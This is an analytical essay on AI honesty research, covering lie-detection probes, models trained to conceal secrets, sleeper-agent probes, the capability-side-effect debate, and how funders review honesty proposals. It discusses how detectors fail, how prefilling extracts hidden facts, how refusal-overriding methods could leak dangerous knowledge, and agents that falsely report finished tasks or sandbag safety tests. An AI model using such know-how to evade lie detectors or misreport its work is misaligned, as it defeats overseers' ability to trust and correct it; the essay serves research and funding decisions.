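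Smith and Chughtai (2025) argued that deception detectors need clearly labelled examples of strategic deception, the kind behind the most serious risks. Cooney and colleagues responded by building 13 test models whose real beliefs show up in their reasoning. *Did you lie?* explains that the creators of the older models had checked only that the behaviour appeared, because most wanted to test auditing methods rather than lie detectors. Both the successes and the failures of earlier lie detection on those models are therefore hard to interpret.

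Fine-tuning a model to detect lies doesn't always help much. Anthropic reported cases where fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned ones. Anthropic also noted that a lie detector assesses only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest in which linear probes worked fairly well within a single scenario. But each of the five probes rated honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. On those datasets, an auditor would do better by guessing than by relying on the probe.

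The contest's best alternative was a trusted language model that judged the conversation by reading it. It could use its own knowledge as a stand-in for what the suspect model knew. This works on questions both models can answer, which make up most current tests. It wouldn't work on a system that knows things no trusted model knows, which is the situation that first motivated research on hidden states. Text-only judges therefore now outperform probes partly because the questions are easy. Asking a model to judge its own statements avoids the problem of a judge that knows less than the suspect, but it requires the model's cooperation.

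### Could trained concealment be too shallow?

Skeptics of all these experiments argue that a short round of fine-tuning only superficially conceals a secret in a model that is otherwise disposed to tell. A model that learned to hide something on its own, through long training that rewarded concealment, might spread the secret through its hidden states and withhold it under many kinds of questioning. Cywiński and colleagues raise this possibility about their own models.

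Good evidence supports the objection, which applies to both kinds of method. Prefilling seems to succeed because the training covered ordinary questions but not half-finished replies. Internal-state methods can also benefit from shallow training. Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for these methods in an earlier draft, but then realised that training on so few examples had left traces of the secret throughout the models' hidden states. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, most of that advantage disappeared.

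Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* may be another case. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until they see a trigger, then do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A probe built only from a yes and a no answer to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers explained this by showing that the training had made the coming misbehaviour very prominent in the hidden states. They left open whether deception that arises naturally would be as prominent.

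*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that a deeper kind of dishonesty is hard to produce on purpose. The researchers trained mid-sized models on the models' own plausible but false reasoning, which had nearly the same effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew made it only slightly more dishonest about other things. They suspect that general deception requires a model to act over time, hold private information and succeed at concealing it. If so, current test models lack most of what would make a real case difficult.

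The usual reply is that no better test with known answers exists, and that a method that fails on a shallow secret has little chance with a deep one. This is a good reason to use the tests to rule methods out, but not to assume that the methods that pass would rank the same on deeper secrets. Prefilling depends on a gap in the concealment, which longer training might close. Reading hidden states works when the model uses the secret, and the model would still have to use it however well it learned to conceal it. Reading hidden states could therefore overtake prefilling in a model that conceals better, although such a model might also represent its secret in a form that today's probes miss.

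Researchers also no longer always have to implant a secret to be able to check what a method finds. Chinese developers trained their models to censor for political reasons, and researchers can find the missing facts in the historical record. Google's training run produced silent hacks that its researchers could recognise from the solutions. In both cases the concealment came from the pressures of real training, though neither involved a model pursuing an aim of its own.

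## Should a gain in capability count against honesty research?

Methods that make a model state what it knows can also make it a better product, and better products bring in money to build stronger systems. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will see this as a drawback. An increase in general ability caused by research meant to improve safety is usually called a capabilities externality, or capability side effect.

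Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and later worked on *Safetywashing* and MASK, argued about this downside with Paul Christiano in early 2023. They were discussing an interview where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress on capabilities had helped with safety, and vice versa.

Christiano agreed that a more capable system is less likely to crash a car or misread a military crisis, but he worried most about systems that try to cause harm, and weak systems can't do much harm even if they try. That risk depends on how safe systems are once they reach a given level of ability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't reduce it. By this standard, a method that closes the knowledge gap counts as alignment progress only if it makes a model more honest than an equally capable model built some other way.

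Hendrycks had no quarrel with this. The two men disagreed about whether safety researchers should avoid work that has capability side effects.

### Which part of truthfulness is a capability?

Hendrycks divides truthfulness into accuracy, which he counts as a capability goal, and calibration and honesty, which he counts as safety goals. He argues that a model that sought the truth as hard as possible would be a general research tool, and that companies would probably use it to build more capable AI. He therefore wants safety researchers to work on honesty and leave accuracy to others.

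Hendrycks's example of honesty research without general side effects was the paper by Burns and colleagues on contrast-consistent search. It's an odd example, because the paper's main result was that the method answered questions more accurately than the models did. It counts as honesty research for Hendrycks because he looks for beliefs inside the model, but under MASK's definition of belief the same result would be a gain in accuracy.

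Hendrycks's more practical test is whether the research also improves performance on almost everything. In computer vision, he measures this with accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. Training a model to resist images altered to fool it lowers ImageNet accuracy, so he counts that training as safety research. If it ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he would expect capability researchers to take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should then move to something else. Contrast-consistent search does better on this test, since Hendrycks could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from research on models' internals. Work on recall failures does badly, because companies already fix many of them by training models to reason.

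Christiano strongly disagreed that honesty work has no side effects. He argued that confident falsehoods from AI systems were holding back many products, including almost anything Google might want to release, so fixing this would be worth a lot of money. Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable is different from making a model more capable. He accepted that companies release systems sooner when people consider them safe, but thought this speeds up AI much less than direct capabilities work does. He also thought the objection would rule out too much, since even warning people about AI risk draws attention and perhaps investment to AI.

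Christiano's objection applies best to broad work on truthfulness. Most confident falsehoods come from ignorance, failed recall or bad calibration, and a method that gets a model to admit a secret aim would fix none of these. But the objection has also become stronger against narrow honesty work since 2023, because companies now give AI agents long tasks. An agent that falsely reports that it has finished wastes the time of everyone who relies on it, so a company with thousands of agents would pay for honest reports.

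Work on accuracy may also improve safety. Truthful models could help people resist automated propaganda. Some plans for supervising advanced AI also depend on checking claims. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Such plans are a much stronger reason to work on verifying difficult claims than to raise trivia scores.

### The trade-off between safety and acceleration

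Christiano proposed weighing the two effects against each other:

value = S − X × C

S is the progress on safety, C is how much the work accelerates AI, and X is how many units of safety it takes to make up for one unit of acceleration. In his example, one project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, and another produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. The first is better if 10 − X is greater than 1, which means whenever X is below 9:

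| X | 10 safety, 1 capability | 1 safety, 0 capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | −2 | 1 |

When X is between 9 and 10, the first project still does more good than harm, but the second is the better choice. A rule against all capability side effects would require choosing the second project whatever the value of X.

In this formula, a gain in capability can only lower a project's value. A probe that raises a trivia score and does nothing else has an S of zero, so its value is at least slightly negative, however small X is. A higher score is therefore not a substitute for evidence of a safety benefit, but it also isn't a good reason to reject a project that has such a benefit.

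X depends on the units used to measure progress. Christiano measures progress by the labour it takes to uncover, so an X of 9 would mean that an hour's worth of capability progress does as much harm as nine hours' worth of safety progress does good. That seems high given the relative sizes of the two fields. One rough estimate put yearly spending at more than $600 billion on AI and less than $0.2 billion on AI safety. Another $0.2 billion would double the safety budget but add only about 0.03% to spending on AI.

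X could still be high if some safety research takes a long time. *A note about differential technological development* rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities, and explains why with a simplified model. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

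If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces, which take 25 years each. Suppose a project completes all 900 of the other person-years but brings advanced AI two years closer. Nobody can then finish any of the long pieces, so the project has done more harm than good. In this model X has no fixed value, because losing two years does no harm unless it leaves too little time for the long pieces. The numbers are made up, though, and nobody knows whether safety research contains pieces that take 25 years, or whether AI could do them faster.

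Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but he didn't want researchers to judge it case by case, because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, face competition and large financial incentives, and are good at justifying what they already want to do. He thought aiming for as few general side effects as possible would lead to better decisions, especially in a large field. Christiano replied that this was a fixed moral rule, applied where most of the good arguments for such rules don't hold. He wanted numerical estimates, and had seen no reasonable ones that supported so much concern about side effects.

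Hendrycks's distrust has some support. A commenter on the note about differential development points out that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like about it. *What just happened?* says that people at AI companies did this, justifying work labelled as alignment with biased guesses about what would have happened without it, and that the boundary between alignment and capabilities research gradually eroded.

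A rule against side effects still requires someone to decide what counts as a general capability. Hendrycks's own classification of contrast-consistent search shows how much that decision depends on judgement. Under either approach, researchers would be less likely to fool themselves about the safety benefit if they measured it directly, for instance by checking whether a method reduces lying.

### Is the acceleration really under 1%?

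Christiano roughly estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and computing power limits what they can do. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

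The 1% figure holds only if a safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. A 1% speed-up would bring ten years of progress forward by about five weeks. Giving up a large share of safety research to avoid that side effect would be a poor trade.

But an average can hide a few very large effects. Hendrycks's example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team used people's ratings to train to follow instructions. He argued that this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete and brought billions of dollars into the field. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting much attention, so he thought critics should object to companies creating hype, not to research that makes products work better.

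Another participant said that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, and gave Christiano's early work on human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that most clever ideas from safety researchers are irrelevant to progress. He thought the field had consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. In his view, people who care about safety sped up progress mainly by correcting that mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He didn't count this as a side effect, because they were deliberately trying to advance capabilities.

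Whether that distinction matters depends on what we want to know. Some people argue that the safety community helped create the leading AI companies and thereby did a large share of the past decade's capability work. Others usually reply that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly, and that AI now attracts so much money that later safety work can't have a similar effect. Christiano's narrower count is more useful for judging a new probe or honesty dataset, because neither is likely to lead anyone to found a company.

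More importantly, the estimate is outdated because AI systems now do part of the research, whereas people did nearly all of it in 2023. A method that improves those systems can therefore speed up the whole field. Suppose AI agents do half of all AI research, and an honesty method makes them 10% more productive because people spend less time checking their reports. This is like adding 5% more labour. At Christiano's rate of 3% more progress for 10% more labour, the method would speed up progress by about 1.5%, which is more than his limit for all safety researchers together.

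These figures are invented, and a 10% improvement would be large for any single method. Better recall of trivia would fall far short of that, because a research agent can look up facts. Christiano's estimate is most likely to fail for projects that make agents' reports trustworthy, which are also among the most useful for safety.

The benefit for safety would grow too. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a future in which huge numbers of fast AI workers advance capabilities. People will struggle to keep up unless AI workers can be used for safety research as well. Slowing capability research would help, but without a slowdown, safety researchers need AI labour they can rely on.

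Honesty probably matters more for that safety work than for capability research. If an agent claims to have made a model faster, someone can check by running the model, but there may be no comparable test for a claim that a model has no hidden aims. More honest agents would speed up both kinds of research, but the gain should be larger where people have little evidence besides the agent's report.

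*Anti-Slop Interventions?* goes further and suggests that the interests of the two fields converge. It builds on John Wentworth's argument that AI is more likely to lead to disaster through "slop", or work that looks good but isn't, than through deliberate scheming. If that is right, a model that makes honest mistakes in safety research is also dangerous, and greater accuracy on such research improves safety. But the model would have to be more accurate on hard questions that people can't easily check, and the probes that recover names and dates haven't been shown to work on those.

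### If others would do the work anyway

People often defend research with capability side effects by saying that companies would soon have done the same thing. For recall failures this is probably true, but the argument also reduces the credit a project can claim. Let p be the share of the safety benefit that others would have produced anyway, and q the same share of the capability gain:

value = (1 − p) × S − X × (1 − q) × C

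If one improvement, such as better recall, produces both effects, then p and q are the same. The value becomes (1 − p) × (S − X × C), which is closer to zero but has the same sign, so a harmful project becomes less harmful but not beneficial. The argument can justify an otherwise harmful project only when companies would have produced the capability gain but not the safety benefit.

If a method has an S of 10 and a C of 1, and X is 12, its unadjusted value is 10 − 12, or −2. If others would have produced 90% of the capability gain but only 20% of the safety benefit, its value is 8 − 1.2, or 6.8. The result therefore depends heavily on whether q is really as high as 90%.

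*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that work doesn't matter because others will soon do it. It says that machine learning, like a market, becomes efficient only under heavy competition, when informed people work to make it so. Christiano's own account of the field supports this objection. If AI researchers spent years neglecting something as simple as training larger models, they could also neglect a useful method from honesty research.

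*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) challenges a similar argument about discussing ideas in public, which holds that nothing a safety researcher writes will be new to capability researchers because they have thought about these questions more deeply. Cameron D. answers that some questions have so many parts, connections to other fields and plausible approaches that a person can know more about them than someone else without having had all of that person's ideas. Cameron D. isn't sure what to do about this and says the answer may be nothing.

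These objections show only that q can be well below 1, not that it usually is. Investment in 2026 is far larger than it was when researchers were slow to train bigger models, so an obvious improvement to a commercial model is now less likely to go unnoticed for long. An unusual idea that takes years to produce results might still go unnoticed.

Christiano also distinguished work that aims to improve capabilities from work that does so by accident. He was more sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner just to study their safety problems, because doing so causes more acceleration and much of the research could wait until such models exist anyway. But if researchers avoided every project with side effects, some of the work would never get done.

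### Can researchers speed up only the abilities that help safety?

In 2026, safety researchers had a related argument about deliberately improving capabilities. Some want to make AI systems better at the skills that safety research needs most, such as philosophy and reasoning about problems with no clear right answer. A critic called this a bad bet because AI systems need many of the same skills to do capability research. The critic added that the plan would leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause.

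The critic's main example was the prompt "let's think step by step". It began as a way to get better answers out of existing models, and researchers then built on the idea by training models to reason, which made them much more capable. This is the most worrying precedent for work on the knowledge gap, because probes and steering are also meant to get more out of a model without teaching it new facts. If one of them worked very well, companies could use it to improve their models at other tasks too.

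A researcher who builds datasets to improve models' philosophical reasoning defended the approach. The researcher agreed that techniques usually carry over from one subject to another, but said that safety researchers can do plenty without inventing new ones, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data or writing tests of philosophical reasoning. Capability researchers had often told this researcher that such data wouldn't help their models much because it is too far from what customers want.

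The defender compared this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One person could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at debating ethics in English. Philosophy might be similar, since models seem to lose skills there that they have elsewhere. When the defender's team worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet sometimes argued that an action was better "because 0>1", though the defender didn't recall such mistakes in other contexts. A little training data on such questions might let a model use the mathematics it already knows.

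The defender's other main reply was that companies already put so much effort into general abilities that outsiders can barely add to it. The critic saw a tension in people saying that models' conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it, but also that they can't speed up AI because companies have already made all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if conceptual reasoning has little in common with the skills that companies train. The defender thinks this is so for parts of philosophy such as ethics, where no experiment or prediction settles the answer. The critic doubts that anyone can improve philosophical reasoning without improving other reasoning of the same kind.

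Neither of them settled this with an experiment, but researchers could train a model on the narrow skill and test whether it improves at ordinary research tasks. The same test would work for honesty methods, and some results already favour them. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty led Qwen3 to reveal facts it already knew, and confession training made models worse at some factual questions.

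The critic also objected that more capable AI won't help safety research unless people can trust it. Current models can flatter and mislead users, so working on alignment directly seemed to the critic at least as useful and less risky. The defender answered that models are already aligned enough to help, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was. The critic's point supports honesty research, because a method that makes models' reports more trustworthy addresses what the critic sees as the bottleneck, even if it also makes the models easier to use for other work.

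The defender was more worried about abilities that companies have little reason to train but that would help an AI system take control, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. Nobody else is working to improve these abilities, so a small group could improve them a lot, and honesty researchers might do so by accident. For instance, data showing how models get past lie detectors could teach a later model to do the same. Such data would barely affect a benchmark of general knowledge, so a rule based only on general capabilities would miss the problem.

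### When the withheld knowledge is dangerous

Some methods pose a risk unrelated to speeding up AI. Developers train models to withhold certain information because it could help someone cause great harm. *A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals* points out that a technique for drawing out what a model believes could also draw out this information, even if the training to withhold it had worked perfectly.

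In principle, honesty and safety don't conflict, because a model can openly refuse to answer and remain honest. Methods that override the refusal cause the problem. A method that makes Qwen3 describe censored events works whether or not the developers had a good reason to withhold them, and it might work just as well on information that nobody should have.

The risk of misuse is greatest for the methods that work best. A probe that only improves answers to trivia questions reveals little that anyone wanted to hide, while a reliable way to extract hidden information from a model would also help people with bad intentions. The risk also depends on who can use the method. Anyone can try a method that needs only a prompt, but a company that keeps its weights private can let its own auditors read hidden states without offering this to customers. It loses that control once it publishes the weights.

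## How should funders and researchers choose among honesty projects?

Christiano's trade-off depends on how much a proposed method will improve safety and how much it will speed up AI. Grant reviewers have to guess both from a few pages of plans and a budget. Funders publish criteria to guide them, and since 2021 those criteria have shifted from truthful answers in general towards deception.

### Truthful AI in 2021, lie detectors in 2025

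Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, included "Truthful and honest AI" as one of four directions in its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Grants went up to $1 million over two years. The funder wanted systems that avoid saying false things and accurately report what they believe, while still performing well on standard benchmarks. Evans, who wrote the detailed guide to this direction, hoped that competitive truthful systems would give people an alternative to misleading ones.

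The benchmark condition set a minimum for capability but no maximum, so a reranking probe that raised a trivia score would have met it easily. Applicants also had to explain how their results would help prevent failures such as an AI system deceiving its evaluators, and Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine those explanations critically. A trivia probe would have had more trouble meeting this second requirement.

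Several of the techniques Evans suggested, such as letting a model search the web, mainly make answers more accurate. For work on internals, Evans was most optimistic about projects aimed directly at the truthfulness or honesty of existing models. The guide also includes an experiment of Christiano's that comes closer to testing honesty. Researchers train a model to translate German, Spanish and French, then train it to answer questions honestly about German and Spanish only. If it translates French well but answers questions about French wrongly, it is unlikely to be ignorant of the answers, and the honesty training has probably failed to carry over to French.

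In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* set aside roughly $40 million for five months of grants across 21 areas, with more available if enough good applications came in. None of the 21 was truthfulness. In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy split work on hidden states mainly between two of them:

- "Applications of white-box techniques" covered methods that use a model's weights or hidden states for some practical purpose. It was one of the funder's favourite areas. The suggested projects included steering models towards truthfulness and getting the best possible performance out of a model during safety tests, in case the model is deliberately doing badly. The guide acknowledged that strong versions of this could make models more capable.
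- "Activation monitoring" covered probes that watch a model as it runs. The funder was especially interested in probes for true and false statements, because an accurate "lie detector for LLMs" would help catch many other kinds of bad behaviour.

Applicants in both areas had to compare their methods with strong baselines. Open Philanthropy knew of few cases where interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, had beaten methods that use only their inputs and outputs.

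Open Philanthropy set two criteria for other research areas that also bear on the knowledge gap. Applicants looking for inputs that make models misbehave had to find cases where a model competently pursued a bad goal, rather than mistakes, which Open Philanthropy expected developers to fix as they made models more capable. Applicants working on written reasoning had to do more than companies already had an incentive to do. Open Philanthropy didn't apply either criterion to probes, but both would count against a project on recall failures.

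### The calls of 2026

Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving. By September 2026 it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Researchers with smaller projects can still approach its technical safety team, whose work includes unsolicited proposals, according to the *Coefficient Giving* page published by MATS, a research training programme.

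Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropic funder, issued the 2026 call closest to this subject, asking for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour or steer models away from it. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists a second, broader call from the same funder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project* describes the fund's terms. For small experiments, Thinking Machines Lab offers credits on its service for training open models, as described in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

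| Funder and subject | Size of grant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, deceptive behaviour | $300,000 to $1 million | deadline 26 May 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | deadline 17 May 2026 |
| UK AISI, alignment | £50,000 to £1 million | closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, safety of open models | up to $50,000 in credits | announced 24 August 2026 |

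In its call for proposals on deception, Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines with no access to a model's weights. It excluded work on improving reasoning accuracy or eliciting capabilities unless the applicants also measured its effect on deception. Reviewers also judged fit, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team and cost.

That rule about accuracy is the main reason a trivia probe is out of scope, because the call defines deception broadly. Its definition includes any contradiction between what a model says and what it "internally represents to be true". Gemma's answer of "BMW", when a probe on its hidden states scores "Volvo" higher, arguably fits that wording, although Gemma had no reason to deceive anyone. A longer definition in the same document refers to things the model knows to be false, which again raises the question of what counts as knowing.

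Schmidt Sciences also describes supervised probing as the best current method for detecting deception. The experiments on Qwen3's censored answers don't support this as a general claim, since asking the model to judge its own statements worked at least as well as a probe. If the claim is wrong, the requirement to beat such baselines should reveal it. The funder was open to negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better than steering based on interpretability.

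UK AISI awarded 60 grants from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million fund included £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute first assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability.

UK AISI's research agenda is more specific. *Interpretability* lists open problems in lie detection, including how to separate an intention to deceive from a belief about what is true, whether detectors stop working once developers train models against them, and whether methods developed on weak models work on stronger ones. It also proposes combining probes with deliberate interrogation. Elsewhere, the agenda applies the lesson of *Safetywashing* at the design stage by calling for a benchmark for research advice whose scores don't simply follow general progress from more computing power and training on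 checkable tasks.

### Truthfulness as practice for a harder problem

The turn towards deception leaves out the view that work on ordinary truthfulness is good preparation for aligning more powerful systems. Jacob Hilton made this case in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), while he was at OpenAI building WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

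Hilton wanted researchers to choose a practical goal that resembles the eventual alignment problem, so that they meet its difficulties early and in a milder form. Building a truthful assistant is such a goal, because the assistant has to compete with untruthful ones and must fail very rarely. People can't always tell whether its answers are true, and Hilton saw signs with WebGPT that training on human judgements was already breaking down. To make further progress, a team would need methods that alignment researchers already want, such as debate between AI systems and training on inputs designed to make the model fail.

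The target was *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have realised this. Hilton proposed that 99.9% of a system's unhedged claims should be free of them, and that 90% of AI researchers without special knowledge of the system should be unable to elicit one within ten messages. Some capability work was acceptable as long as it didn't become the main focus. For instance, WebGPT's search made it more capable but also gave people references for checking its answers.

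Hilton considered several objections, including that more truthful models would attract investment in larger ones. The strongest is that a team working towards this goal could lose sight of alignment, because negligent falsehoods include recall failures as well as lies. Gemma's answer "BMW" probably counts as a negligent falsehood, since Gemma could nearly recognise the right answer when asked to check it. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 290 are careless errors or recall failures and 10 are deliberate lies. A team could reach the 99.9% target by fixing all 290 and none of the lies. The ten-message test might catch lies about a subject that researchers think to ask about, such as Xinjiang, but it would be much less likely to catch lies about an aim that nobody suspects.

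Hilton called the worry about focus "pretty reasonable" and thought projects designed around a particular method might be the most valuable to add. Hilton's answer was to mix the two kinds of project. Hilton also doubted that anyone outside the alignment community would soon take an interest in negligent falsehoods. That doubt hasn't held up for recall failures, which companies have reduced by training models to reason.

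The argument still applies to claims that people find hard to check, because progress on those requires the methods Hilton wanted to develop. It gives little support to a probe that recovers names and dates. Hilton also thought truthfulness work would be most useful if transformative AI was 10 to 40 years away, so a funder who expects it much sooner has less reason to fund that work as a long warm-up.

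### Five questions for a grant reviewer

A reviewer who accepts part of Hilton's argument still has to tell the useful projects from the others. These questions do most of the sorting:

1. Is the gap a recall failure or withholding?
2. Does the method beat baselines that use only the model's outputs?
3. Does honesty rise when accuracy stays the same?
4. Does the method work on models trained to conceal something?
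5. Would a company do the work anyway?

Applicants can often find out with little effort why a model fails to give a fact it knows. They can let the model reason, sample several answers and change the incentives. If reasoning recovers the fact, as it often did for GPT-5, the problem was probably recall. If the model gives the fact in one setting but contradicts it in another where the incentives favor a false answer, withholding is more likely. Some cases will stay unclear, and applicants who admit this are more credible than those who call every wrong answer a lie.

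The right baseline for a probe depends on how much labelled data is available. According to Open Philanthropy's guide, applicants with plenty of labelled examples should compare their probe with the model itself fine-tuned as a classifier, and those with few should compare it with the model given only a prompt. Experiments on the knowledge gap suggest adding a corrected yes-or-no threshold and a simple predictor based on length and formatting. A probe that loses to all of these baselines may still be worth funding if combining it with them gives better results than they achieve without it.

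*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), a position paper from the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for much more investment in methods that read a model's internals, partly because text-only methods can't reach knowledge a model holds but doesn't express. This isn't always true, since auditors have drawn out hidden facts by prefilling a model's reply. The paper's stronger argument is that a probe may avoid the need for a trusted monitor capable enough to supervise the model.

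Researchers can hold accuracy fixed by establishing the model's beliefs before applying the method, then changing only its replies under pressure. False beliefs make the most informative test cases. Suppose a model believes that BMW makes the Volvo B58 but says "Stellantis" because a prompt gives it a reason to. A method that gets it to say "BMW" has made it honest, while one that gets it to say "Volvo" has made it truthful and has probably found the fact instead of the model's belief.

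Tests on models trained to conceal something are most convincing when the people running the method don't know what the model is hiding. Otherwise, researchers can keep adjusting the method until it finds the secret they planted. Schmidt Sciences has announced a competition in which teams must detect deceptive behaviours that they don't know about in advance.

It is hardest to judge whether a company would do the work. One clue is whether the failures become rarer across a developer's successive models without the proposed method. Reviewers should ask about the safety benefit and the capability gain separately, since companies may be eager to produce only one of them.

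A strict reviewer could use this list to reject good early research. Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth without labels would have done badly on it in 2022 because they hadn't tested it on a model that lies. Yet it started a useful line of work on a problem companies had little reason to study. So reviewers should ask what a project will measure, without requiring that it has already succeeded. But test models are now available, so an applicant in 2026 who doesn't plan to use any should explain why.

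### Three proposals

Imagine three teams that each want $300,000 for a year's work. All their figures are invented.

The first team wants to improve answers to factual questions. Its probe scores 100 sampled answers and returns the best one. In a pilot, this raised accuracy from 22% to 25%. Returning the most probable sample, which doesn't require access to hidden states, gave 24%, and letting the model reason gave 31%. The team also has no plan to measure honesty. The reviewer should turn down the proposal, and could suggest adding a test in which the model has a reason to lie.

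The second team does just that. It uses the same probe to choose among replies to 1,000 prompts that put pressure on the model to lie, as in the MASK benchmark, and it plans to report MASK's honesty score. The reviewer should ask for all the counts behind that score, and for a comparison with a one-sentence instruction to be honest. The results could look like this:

| | No method | Probe | Honesty instruction |
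|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 350 | 250 | 270 |
| Stated its belief | 200 | 210 | 280 |
| Evaded the question | 150 | 240 | 150 |
| Had no clear belief | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Honesty score | 65% | 75% | 73% |

The probe gets a higher honesty score than the instruction, but 90 of the 100 lies it removed became evasions. The instruction removed fewer lies, but every lie it removed became an honest statement. A team that reported only the score would have wrongly concluded that the probe makes the model more open than the instruction does.

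This project is still worth a grant, though probably a smaller one than the team requested. If a probe trained on trivia reduces lying, that is evidence that research on recall can help with honesty. If it doesn't, other teams can stop assuming that such a probe will. Either result would be more useful than a one-point gain in accuracy, and the test needs little beyond the probe the first team already has.

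The third team wants to find facts that models conceal. It uses a probe to read hidden states while a model does a task that depends on the secret, and tests the method on models with implanted secrets and on Qwen3's censored subjects. A separate group chooses the 20 hidden facts. In the pilot, an auditor with ten guesses per fact found 14 of them using text-only methods and 12 using the probe. With five guesses from each approach, the auditor found 18. The limit on guesses matters because without it, adding the probe's guesses to the text-only ones could never reduce the number of facts found.

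Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 criteria, this pilot would count in the team's favour. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform text-only baselines, so a reviewer there might hesitate over a probe that does worse than the baseline when used alone. The pilot used only 20 facts, so reviewers at either funder should want a larger test before trusting the difference.

| | Facts | Lying under pressure | Concealed facts |
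|---|---|---|---|
| Type of gap | recall failure | withholding under pressure | withholding, even when asked directly |
| Beats output-only baselines? | no, since reasoning does better | not yet known | only in combination |
| More honest at the same accuracy? | not measured | the main thing to measure | not the aim, since it detects facts without changing answers |
| Tested on trained concealment? | no | no | yes |
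| Would a company do it? | very probably | in part | probably for agents' reports, less so for hidden aims |

The third method can show an auditor what a model is hiding while the model still denies it. A reviewer who cares most about honest answers might therefore prefer the second project, but one who worries about hidden aims should prefer the third.

### Where two reviewers would disagree

The third project also has the largest capability side effect. The same probe could flag AI agents that falsely report finishing a task, which would make those agents more useful to companies. Suppose a reviewer subtracts what companies would do anyway and arrives at these estimates:

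| Project | Safety benefit | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0 | 0.05 |
| Lying under pressure | 1 | 0.05 |
| Concealed facts | 5 | 0.5 |

The value of each project then depends on X, the number of units of safety it takes to make up for one unit of acceleration:

| X | Facts | Lying under pressure | Concealed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
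| 9 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1 |

A reviewer who sets X at 1 would fund the work on concealed facts first. The test of lying under pressure ranks higher once X exceeds about 8.9, and above 10 the work on concealed facts does more harm than good. A reviewer who sets X at 12 would therefore reject that work and fund the test. Neither reviewer would fund the trivia probe, so they disagree about the work on concealed facts, which has the greatest potential benefit for safety.

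The estimate of 5 may be an average over very different outcomes, such as a one-in-ten chance of a benefit of 50. EA Funds, which launched a fund for early-stage AI projects in 2026, expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A funder with that approach would accept a high chance that the probe fails on realistic secrets. But a method that works unexpectedly well could also increase capabilities more, so a reviewer who is optimistic about the benefit shouldn't assume that the capability gain will stay at 0.5.

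Instead of rejecting the project, the cautious reviewer could ask the team to drop the work on agents' reports and share its method only with auditors. Limiting access would also reduce the risk that someone uses the method to extract dangerous information. Hilton likewise recommended special care over publication and deployment when truthfulness research has commercial value. But other researchers would find it harder to check the results, which matters because several promising probes in this field have failed on new data.

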